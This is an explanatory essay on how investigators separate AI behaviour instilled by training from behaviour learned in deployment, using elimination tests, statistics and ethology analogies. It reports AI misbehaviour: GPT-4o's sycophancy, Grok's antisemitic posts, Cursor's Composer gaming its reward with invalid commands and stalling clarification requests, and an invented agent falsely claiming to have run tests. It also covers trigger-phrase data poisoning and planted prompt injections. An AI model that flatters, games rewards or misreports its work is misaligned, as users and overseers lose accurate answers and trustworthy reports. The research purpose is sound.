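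The answer can also depend on how the behaviour is described. Suppose the chatbot tells Marta that her poem about a lighthouse is the finest it has read. Its habit of praising poems may have come from training, but the reference to a lighthouse came from Marta's poem. The nest building of Eibl-Eibesfeldt's inexperienced rats had similarly mixed origins. A claim about origins should therefore specify which part of a behaviour it covers.

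### Instructions that become training, and notes that last

Suppose a developer adds "be brief" to a chatbot's system prompt, likes the result, and then trains the model until it is brief without the instruction. Has the origin of its brevity changed?

Researchers do much the same with users' corrections. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes that a model can often infer from a user's complaint how to improve its last answer, but loses the improvement when the complaint is no longer in its context. The paper aims to train such improvements into the weights. This is difficult because a user who complains about a long email may still want long explanations, and some complaints don't justify a lasting change. The method therefore has to determine both what each change is and when it should apply.

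For both the instruction and the complaint, the answer depends on which weights we ask about. In the original model, the brevity was learned in deployment and would have disappeared if the instruction were removed. Retraining then instilled it in the new weights, so someone testing them would find it with no prompt at all, even though it began as a line in a prompt.

A memory file is easier to classify. It may last for years and may look to the user like a permanent part of the assistant's character, but the model still reads it as text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes stored text from weights because someone can delete a harmful document, whereas no one knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Notes can also outlast the weights. If the developer installs a new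 model and keeps the files, the new model will still call Marta by her name.

The effects of training and deployment are harder to separate when the model writes the notes itself. A model that training has made too generous with praise may record that Marta is a gifted poet. In the next session it reads this and praises her more warmly than before. Deleting the note would reduce the praise, so the extra warmth in that session was learned in deployment. But while the model learned from Marta that she is a poet, it added "gifted" largely because of a habit from training.

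### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 a real AI assistant became much more flattering within a few days, and its training, its instructions and its memory were all plausible causes.

On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and by Friday all users had it. ChatGPT now agreed with people who clearly needed to be challenged. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

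OpenAI then published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company wrote that it had meant to improve the model's default personality but had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. MacStories, a technology site, pointed its readers to commentators who had noticed a change in the system prompt and had suspected that it might be the cause.

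OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, was more detailed. The update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

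OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results were good, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured flattery. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", while a small group of ordinary users seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in the reward.

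So which class does the flattery belong to? The evidence favours calling it training-instilled. 

The flattery appeared with the new weights and affected users in general, and OpenAI's account of the rewards explains how training could have produced it. OpenAI also remedied it by restoring the old version. But the restoration did not isolate the effect of the weights, because OpenAI had changed the system prompt the night before and the update had included work on memory. The company published no measurements with each change removed in turn.

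Memory may have played a smaller part. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's saved memories made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Researchers have since measured such effects in other models. Where memory does increase flattery, training probably supplies the tendency to please and the memories supply the opinions and hopes that the model endorses.

The model did not learn to flatter during deployment, even though the thumbs-up ratings came from people using ChatGPT. The version they rated learned nothing from the ratings because its weights did not change. The ratings were used to train its successor. A thumbs-up also contains very little information, so it cannot show a model how to compliment someone. It can only increase the frequency of a kind of answer that the model already gives.

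### What one version passes to the next

Biologists have a similar difficulty with experience that crosses generations. Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland revisited Tinbergen's 1963 scheme in *Tinbergen's four questions* (2013) and stressed that animals inherit more than genes. Parents can pass on chemical marks that affect how genes work, and the young can learn habits from their elders. A parent's experience may then be part of what its offspring start life with, so the history of a lineage and the development of an individual are harder to separate than they looked in 1963.

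The flattering version of GPT-4o is a close parallel to the water flea whose young grow armour without having met a predator. Testing that version with no memories and no earlier conversation could correctly show that it had not learned to flatter from its current users, but would not show that users had played no part in its flattery.

The parallel has limits, because software passes on changes much more freely than animals do. Rahwan and colleagues point out that most animals inherit once, from two parents, whereas an improvement in one driverless car can reach millions of others in a single update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattering update. But a developer can keep the old weights, the ratings and the record of what went into each reward, while a water flea leaves no comparable record.

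### Weights that change during use

Training and use would be harder to tell apart if a model's weights changed as it worked. In December 2025, the law professor Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reported the same a month later. Companies may collect feedback and train a new version on it, but the collection and the training are separate steps.

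Some specialised products have shortened the interval between those steps. The best-documented case comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor deploys a checkpoint, gathers billions of pieces of text from users' sessions with it, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. If the new checkpoint passes a set of tests, it replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

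Composer also learned some unwanted habits. At first Cursor discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

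Like GPT-4o's flattery, these habits are training-instilled in every checkpoint that has them, because each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it and its successor learns from that use. But if Cursor shortened the cycle to five minutes, and then updated a single running copy after every message, that copy would be learning from information it met in use. The result would be deployment-learned even though it was stored in the weights. There is no obvious point in this progression where behaviour stops being training-instilled and becomes deployment-learned, so an investigator has to name a starting checkpoint and count whatever the model learns after that as learned in use.

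That choice could matter in court. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer who takes care that a model does not discriminate by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance business, and an insurance agent then uses it in ways that gradually and unintentionally make it discriminate against clients. If we count from the software company's version, the model learned this fault in deployment. If someone copies the resulting weights and sells them to a second insurance agent, that agent's copy has the fault from the start.

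If a model has updated its own weights in deployment, an elimination test that only clears its context would leave the new learning in place, and the behaviour would wrongly appear to come from the original training. The researcher would also have to restore the starting weights, which is possible only if someone has saved them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring developers to log what a model learns in deployment, partly because it would otherwise be hard to tell whether an incident came from the original training, later learning or both.

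### Research on continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning without retraining from scratch. Its main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. A model could lose its training to refuse harmful requests this way, since updates can change the weights that store it just as they can change the rest.

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes two partial remedies. Developers can mix old training data with the new, or they can freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. The extra weights take up about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google lets business customers adjust its Gemini models this way. This second method works for small changes but less well for large new skills.

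*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports on a model with eight billion weights that trained on its conversations as they happened. It started level with its comparison model, then won over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. In another run, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 interactions, and the model adapted to each without catastrophic forgetting. They also tested whether the model could follow an abrupt reversal, from a preference for concise and casual answers to one for detailed and professional ones. These experiments tested changes in style, so they don't show that the model can learn a new body of knowledge this way.

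Forgetting is one reason to leave a released model's weights alone, but *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the greatest drawback of updating them is the loss of certification. By the time an organisation relies on a model, people have measured its performance, searched it for dangerous behaviour and tested it with other software, and all of that work applies only to that exact set of weights.

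Partly for this reason, some researchers expect most learning in deployment to happen through notes and long contexts. *When Memories Get Good* argues with fair confidence that these can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback in deployment while their weights stay frozen. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues instead that methods for updating weights may be closer to working than people think, and warns that much safety research assumes frozen weights.

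Experiments in this field also have to keep the two routes apart, and *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) does so simply. The researchers train a model on twenty facts, one at a time, and after each one they ask it questions with none of the facts in the prompt. Whatever the model has gained from the training must then be in its weights. For comparison, they ask the original model the same questions with the relevant fact in the prompt.

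## The elimination test for a language model, step by step

Asking a model the same question with and then without a fact in its prompt is an elimination test with a single factor. A working assistant's answers depend on many factors, including its instructions, saved notes, documents and tools. To find out where a habit came from, an investigator has to remove these systematically and count how often the habit still appears.

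### The procedure

The investigator begins by defining the behaviour and writing a rule for scoring it. Suppose a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software by itself, sometimes reports tests that it never ran. The rule could be to count each case where the agent claims in its final message that it ran the tests but the log of its commands contains no record of them. "The agent is dishonest" would be too vague to score. Two people reading the same transcript should give it the same score, and if another model does the scoring, people need to check a sample of its scores.

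A careless rule can make a behaviour seem to persist when it doesn't. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested whether a saved note about a user's mistaken belief would lead a model to repeat the mistake. They asked each factual question once by itself and once after such a note. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 24.3% for flattery without the note and 52.3% with it, while its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. A model can't flatter a user whose belief it has never seen, so the 24.3% presumably consists of ordinary errors that happened to match the belief, and it is not evidence of a trained habit. The notes raised the flattery score by 28 percentage points.

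Next, the investigator lists the deployment factors and decides how to remove each one.

| Deployment factor | How to remove or control it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Leave it out, or delete it line by line |
| Conversation history | Make the request in a new conversation |
| Stored memory | Start with empty memory files |
| Retrieved documents | Turn off the search, or return an empty result |
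| Tools | Disconnect them, or return fixed results |
| Other agents | Run the agent alone |
| Sampling settings | Hold them constant, then repeat at other values |
| Hidden instructions from the provider | Run the weights on one's own computers, if they are public |
| Weight updates | Load the checkpoint from the day of release |

Sampling settings control how random the choice of each word is. The investigator can vary these settings but not remove them, because the program needs some way to choose words. Someone who uses a model through the company that runs it usually can't control hidden instructions or weight updates.

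An investigator can often remove a factor in more than one way. Deleting a system prompt, for example, may give a different result from replacing it with a bland one of the same length. Cherep and colleagues cite experiments on earlier learning programs in which two supposedly equivalent versions of a task produced quite different behaviour. If a result depends on how the prompt was removed, the investigator should report that.

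The investigator then removes the factors, both one at a time and together. Removing them only one at a time would miss duplicates, as it did with the ducklings that could hear either themselves or their siblings. If both the system prompt and a saved note tell an agent to keep its reports positive, deleting just one may change nothing. Factors can also have an effect only in combination, as OpenAI suspected of the changes behind GPT-4o's flattery. But testing every combination of nine factors, each present or absent, would take 2⁹, or 512, settings, and 51,200 runs at 100 tasks per setting. A reasonable compromise is to test the agent with all factors present, with each removed alone, with all removed together, and with any pairs that look like duplicates removed.

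Every run should start from a fresh copy, with the same weights and files and no trace of earlier runs. The investigator also needs to repeat runs, because the same model can act differently on the same task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) organises results into scenarios, tasks and repeated samples to separate chance variation between runs from differences between tasks. Even a hundred runs of one task would reveal little about the agent's behaviour on others.

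Finally, the investigator reports how often the behaviour occurred in each setting, with an interval that shows how much chance could have changed each figure.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company, the operator, has built a product around a coding agent that has a system prompt from the operator and a memory of past sessions. An investigator gives the agent the same 100 tasks in each of four settings and counts the tasks on which it falsely claims to have run tests.

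| | With the operator's prompt | Without the operator's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 30 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Without memory | 28 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Removing the memory alone lowers the rate by 2 percentage points, and removing the prompt alone lowers it by 24. Removing both lowers it by 25, close to the 26 we would expect if the two effects added up, so we see no sign that the memory and the prompt duplicate each other's effects.

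If we treat the settings as separate samples, the 95% interval for the prompt's effect runs from about 14 to 34 points, so the prompt clearly matters. The interval for the memory's effect runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 10. The test did not detect an effect of memory, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

Comparing the results task by task would reveal more than the net change of 2. The false claim may have disappeared from two tasks while the other 98 stayed the same. Or it may have disappeared from sixteen tasks and appeared on fourteen others, which would suggest a lot of chance variation, or a memory that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures how often agents break rules, makes this kind of comparison with matched pairs of tasks that share the same model and scenario and differ only in the condition under study.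 It then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcome changed to check whether significantly more of them changed in one direction than in the other.

The most important figure for the origin of the behaviour is the last one, 5 in 100. The usual textbook formula gives it a 95% interval of 0.7% to 9.3%. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that this formula makes intervals too narrow when there are few cases. With 100 cases, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper's recommendations include the Wilson interval, which cannot extend below zero. For 5 in 100, the Wilson interval is 2.2% to 11.2%.

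The investigator can now write a negative conclusion of the kind that Tinbergen accepted in 1963:

*On these 100 tasks, with these weights, the agent falsely claimed to have run tests in 5% of cases (95% interval 2.2% to 11.2%) when it had neither its memory nor the operator's prompt. It does not need either of them in order to make such claims.*

Most of the original 30 cases depended on the prompt, and the few that remain may have a different cause. These results do not show that training produced the false claims, that the prompt taught the agent to make them, or that the memory is harmless.

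### When the count is zero

If the agent had made no false claims in the 100 runs of the last setting, its true rate could still be about 3%. A model that makes a false claim on 3% of tasks has a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, of getting through 100 tasks without one. The textbook formula would wrongly give an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval puts the upper limit slightly above 3%, at 3.7%. For larger samples, three divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of the upper limit, so 1,000 clean runs are still compatible with a rate of about 0.3%.

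This matters when a developer wants to show that a fault has gone. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model that a developer had trained to write a safe comparison of two secret codes. Two thousand attempts by either the trained model or the original typically produced no unsafe comparison, so the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

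They also developed a method that takes less compute. It reverses the change that training made to the model's word probabilities and exaggerates the reversal until failures become common. The researchers count the failures under these exaggerated conditions and use the trend to estimate the original rate. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured directly. The method requires the model's weights from both before and after training, which an outside investigator may not have.

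### Four premises

Many people will want to go beyond the negative conclusion and infer that a behaviour which survives the test came from training. That inference depends on four premises:

1. The list of deployment factors is complete.
2. Removing a factor takes away the information in it and nothing else that the behaviour needs.
3. The stripped-down setting is a neutral baseline.
4. Whatever remains came from training.

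The negative conclusion requires much less. If the memory files really were empty and the agent still made false claims, then it did not need the memory to make them, even if the investigator missed some other factor.

A complete list matters most when a behaviour persists. If the investigator overlooks a hidden instruction from the provider to sound confident, the agent will keep claiming in every setting that it has run tests, and the investigator will attribute the claims to the weights when the instruction caused them.

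The premise about removing only information matters most when a behaviour disappears. The operator's prompt in the example may include a request to end each task with a report on testing. Without that request, the agent may stop writing reports, which would remove the false claims along with the true ones. Disconnecting a tool might instead increase the behaviour, because an agent that can no longer run tests has more occasion to lie about them.

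Interpreting either outcome requires a neutral baseline, because a model without instructions is still in a particular setting and may behave unusually there.

The last premise could be false, because the test leaves the agent with a task as well as its weights. If past developers on a project wrote "all tests pass" on every change without checking, an agent working on that project might copy them. It would then have learned the habit during the test rather than in training. Lorenz had the same worry about his sticklebacks. An investigator can guard against this by using many unrelated tasks.

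### Why models suit the test better than animals

The elimination test has two important advantages over the deprivation experiment. An investigator can make a hundred exact copies of a model and give each a different setting, while an ethologist comparing two upbringings needs two animals, which differ in their genes and in countless small experiences. The investigator can also return a model to exactly its earlier state by clearing its context, but an ethologist can't undo a fish's experience of seeing a dummy.

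A fresh copy also has no hidden experience of deployment, because saved weights do not change in storage. Only training has shaped them, and the investigator wants to know whether training produced the behaviour. An ethologist, by contrast, can never be sure that an animal learned nothing relevant before the test.

If the agent makes a false claim at the end of a long session, the investigator can restore the session to just before the claim and continue it a hundred times, changing one line each time. This kind of replay has no real counterpart in work with animals, where an ethologist might wait years to see the same rare behaviour again in similar circumstances.

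These advantages depend on how the experimenter accesses the model. Someone who uses a model through its provider cannot be sure that the weights and hidden instructions stay the same from one day to the next. If all the runs with memory take place on Monday and all the runs without it on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like an effect of memory. Alternating the two kinds of run reduces this risk.

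If a behaviour persists in fresh copies of the model across varied tasks, that is strong evidence that training produced it. Lehrman's objection, that an isolated animal still grows up in an environment, is weaker here because so little of the deployment setting remains. It is much harder to interpret the result if the behaviour disappears, because the removed factor may have taught the model the behaviour, only triggered it, or provided something else that the behaviour needed.

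OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of persistence. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which added a playful system prompt. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this prompt, but those responses contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate nearly 80 times that of other responses.

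These figures don't establish that the prompt was responsible. A third of the mentions came from responses without it, and GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The comparison between users is weak evidence by itself, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask it about different things. OpenAI's measurements during training are more convincing, because mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company eventually traced the habit to a training reward.

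The Grok chatbot is a case of disappearance. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Grok's developer, xAI, said it had conducted "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation removes one part to see what changes). It blamed three passages: a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging.

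The ablations are good evidence that Grok would not have behaved this way without those lines. But the lines do not mention Hitler, so the content of the replies must have come from either posts on X or training, and deleting the instructions could not show which.

### Flattery with and without a user's history

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a study that closely resembles an elimination test, although they wanted to know how context affects flattery, not where flattery comes from. They asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, and the students made an average of 90 requests each. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation.

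The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had behaved badly. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any student could plausibly have sent them, ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and gave them to five models. An answer counted as flattery if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o scored the answers, and its scores matched the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers.

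Each model answered in four settings: with no context, with a student's real conversation history, with a short profile that software had extracted from that history, and with unrelated conversations that another model had generated, which were as long as the history. The unrelated conversations controlled for the effect of simply having a lot of text in the context.

| Model | Flattery with no context | Change with the user's history | Change with a memory profile |
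|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |

The results with no context are the most informative about the origin of flattery. Without any history or profile, the models still failed to criticise the user in 30% to 73% of answers, so all five could flatter without any information about the user beyond the request itself. This is fairly strong evidence that the tendency came from training, though the scorer's errors could account for part of the lower rates.

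The table does not show the effect of the memory profiles alone. Jain and colleagues presented each profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, so removing the profile also removed the instruction. They suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user.

The unrelated conversations also increased flattery, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, compared with 4, 12 and 25 for the students' real histories. Much of the apparent response to the user was therefore probably a response to having any long conversation in the context. Without this control, an investigator would have assumed that clearing the history removed only information about the user. The Llama figures need some caution because the researchers excluded cases where the model produced nonsense, which happened with 55% of the unrelated conversations and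 38% of the real ones.

Jain and colleagues studied a second kind of flattery, in which a model slants its explanations towards the user's politics. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini suggest government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated how closely each answer matched their views on a four-point scale. History alone did not significantly change the ratings. But the better a model could guess a student's politics from the history, the higher the student rated the match, by up to about half a point. A model can tailor an answer to someone's politics only if it has information about those politics, so this slant depended on what the model had learned in use.

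In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested the content of memories separately from the prompt that presents them. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then gave models a related question with no context, with the full conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to the user's error. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from a system called Mem0. On science and medical questions, the corresponding rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

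Bensal and colleagues explain that a few notes had more effect than the whole conversation they came from because the memory systems tend to save what the user believes and drop the assistant's corrections. When the simulated user admitted the error during the conversation, flattery on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

The researchers then varied the notes and the prompt separately. Replacing the full conversation with extracted notes multiplied flattery by an average of 2.38 on the science questions and 1.55 on the moral ones. Changing to a memory system's prompt multiplied it by 1.84 and 1.31, respectively. The instruction that worried Jain and colleagues may therefore explain part of their result, but probably not all.

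GPT-5.2's flattery rate was close to zero without context, but a low rate was guaranteed because the score counted only questions that the model had already answered correctly without context. The result therefore doesn't show that training gave the model no tendency to flatter. Jain and colleagues' test had no such restriction, which partly explains why flattery persisted without context in their study but almost vanished in this one.

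### Automating the removal

Removing parts of a context by hand is impractical when the context is long. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) automates the process to find which parts of the context led a model to write a given statement in its answer.

The simplest approach would be to delete each sentence of the context in turn and see how much less likely the statement becomes. This takes as many runs as there are sentences, and it misses duplicates. ContextCite instead deletes a random half or so of the sentences at once, and does this many times with different selections. For each shortened context it calculates the probability *p* that the model would produce the same statement. It then fits an equation of the form

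log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was absent, and so on for the others. The weight *w*₁ (not to be confused with the weights of the model) estimates how much the first sentence contributed. The fitting procedure sets most of these values to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why the method needs so few runs. In one example, 32 shortened contexts were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

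The method can reveal instructions planted in a document to hijack a model. In tests, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. An investigator could use the same design on the whole prompt, memory and tools, switching each on and off at random. The investigator would have to count how often the behaviour occurs, because the probability of one exact statement doesn't measure a general habit.

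If no part of the context receives a high score, the model may have relied on what it learned in training, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe other explanations. Their equation adds up separate contributions, so it can fail when many sentences contain the same information and only deleting all of them would make a difference. A statement may also depend on the context indirectly. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the model's previous sentence, and the method may find no source for it in the context.

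Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. This removes one fact and adds a false one, and either could cause a change in the model's answer.

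## Behaviour taught by the context and behaviour only set off by it

If an investigator deletes part of a model's context and a behaviour disappears, the deleted text may have taught the model that behaviour, or it may only have triggered something the model had already learned in training. An elimination test cannot by itself distinguish the two. Lorenz saw the same difficulty with his sticklebacks, and warned that a fish may fail to attack just because the test lacks the usual trigger.

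### A phrase that produces gibberish

The clearest example of elicited behaviour is one that researchers deliberately trained into language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document contained a little ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen pieces of words.

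The researchers then gave the trained models the openings of ordinary documents, with and without the phrase. After training on 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish when the phrase was present and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough to produce this effect. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but similar-looking phrases did not.

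Suppose a deployed assistant retrieves a web page containing the phrase and writes gibberish. The gibberish stops when an investigator turns off the search tool and returns when the investigator turns it back on. The assistant learned this behaviour from the 250 documents and the page only set it off, though the test could easily be taken as evidence that the assistant learned it from the page. The page contains no gibberish and no instruction to write any, and a model that had never trained on those documents would not be expected to react to the phrase. Blocking the page would leave the fault in every copy of the model.

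The assistant does not write gibberish without the phrase, but this does not show that it learned to write gibberish from the page.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Worked examples in a prompt are harder to classify than a trigger phrase, because they contain relevant information that the model may or may not use. Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a seventeenth without a label. A model that labels it correctly may have learned from the examples which reviews get which label. But it could already recognise praise from its training, so the examples may only have shown it what the task was.

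Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named these possibilities in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the examples show the model which familiar task to perform, and the model performs it using what it learned in training. In task learning, the model learns a new pairing of inputs and labels from the examples. Task recognition is therefore a kind of elicited behaviour, while the pairing in task learning is deployment-learned.

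Early evidence favoured recognition. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so that a glowing review might be marked "negative". Performance usually fell by between 0 and 5 percentage points across 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, whereas it should have collapsed if models learned the pairing from the examples. Other changes often did more damage. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences, for instance, typically lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. The examples apparently helped by showing the kind of text, the possible labels and the layout.

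In a stricter test, described in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the examples but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the reversed pairing would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly followed the reversed labels. The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which don't indicate whether a review is favourable. Large models could still do the task, while small ones did much worse than with ordinary labels.

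Pan and colleagues explained part of the difference between these results. With random labels, performance stayed about the same as models got larger and as the number of examples grew from 8 to 32. With arbitrary labels such as numbers, performance improved with both model size and the number of examples. Min and colleagues had mostly tested smaller models with 16 examples, where recognition accounts for nearly all of the performance.

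Besides size, training affects whether a model follows reversed labels. Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM could follow them to some extent, scoring as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM trained on instructions could not get below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols restored this ability, although that training included no reversed labels.

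Newer work on small models gives mixed results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models cannot learn reversed labels. On two collections of film reviews, 51.6% and 52.6% of their answers matched the reversed labels, about what guessing would give. The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this is not further evidence, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned reversed labels on tasks that depended on understanding the text. An investigator therefore can't assume from a model's small size that it only recognises tasks.

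### When models acquire each ability

Researchers have also studied when these abilities appear in training, mostly by training small models on artificial tasks for which the ideal answer can be calculated. One of the tasks in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses urns of coloured balls, each with its own mixture of colours. The model sees a series of balls drawn from one urn and has to predict the next.

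A model can do this by working out which of its training urns the balls came from. Suppose it trained on only two urns, one with 10% red balls and one with 60%, and now sees eight balls, five of them red. The 60% urn is far more likely, so the model should give the next ball an almost 60% chance of being red. It learned the 60% figure in training and used the draws only to identify the urn.

Or the model can estimate the mixture from the draws themselves. If every mixture is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that the next ball has colour *a* is

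(*n*ₐ + 1) / (*t* + *K*)

where *n*ₐ is the number of balls of that colour so far, *t* is the number of draws and *K* is the number of possible colours. With four colours and five red balls in eight draws, this gives (5 + 1) / (8 + 4), or 50%. This figure comes from the context, although training supplied the method.

Both methods work well on a familiar urn, and with enough draws they give nearly the same answer. But if a new urn has 30% red balls, the estimate from the draws will approach 30%, while a model that only recognises its training urns will keep choosing between 10% and 60%.

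Wurgaft and colleagues found that models trained on a moderate number of urns first used the general method and later switched to relying on the memorised urns. They explain this order as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. A network learns the general method early because it is simpler, but memorising fits the training data better and replaces the general method once the network has seen enough data. The switch came later when there were more urns, with the delay growing faster than the number of urns, and with enough urns it might never happen.

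Other studies agree with much of this. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained models on linear functions and found that more diverse training tasks led to a solution that also worked on new tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) trained a model on documents from 512 invented topics. At first, its predictions improved on both familiar and new topics, approaching the same formula as for the urns. The mechanism is less certain. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) accounts for the rise and later loss of the general ability using a simpler statistical method without competing circuits, so such circuits may not be needed to explain what happens in the network.

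The same network may therefore learn a new task from its context at one checkpoint but only recognise familiar tasks at a later one. We don't know how closely large language models follow this pattern, because their training text is far more varied than a few hundred urns.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used made-up words in a setup closer to ordinary language models. Their prompts defined endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", such as *-or* for big, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. They showed three of the four combinations, such as *zud-or-um* for one big zud, then asked for the fourth, many big wugs. A model that applies the definitions should answer *wug-or-nak*, while one that copies the nearest example will answer *wug-or-um*.

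Of 17 models, eight clearly favoured the correct form, six clearly favoured the copy, and three were in between. Size didn't determine which form a model favoured, since one with 12 billion weights copied and one with 1.7 billion applied the definitions. Both kinds of answer depend on the context, but on different parts of it, so an investigator could not tell them apart by deleting the whole prompt.

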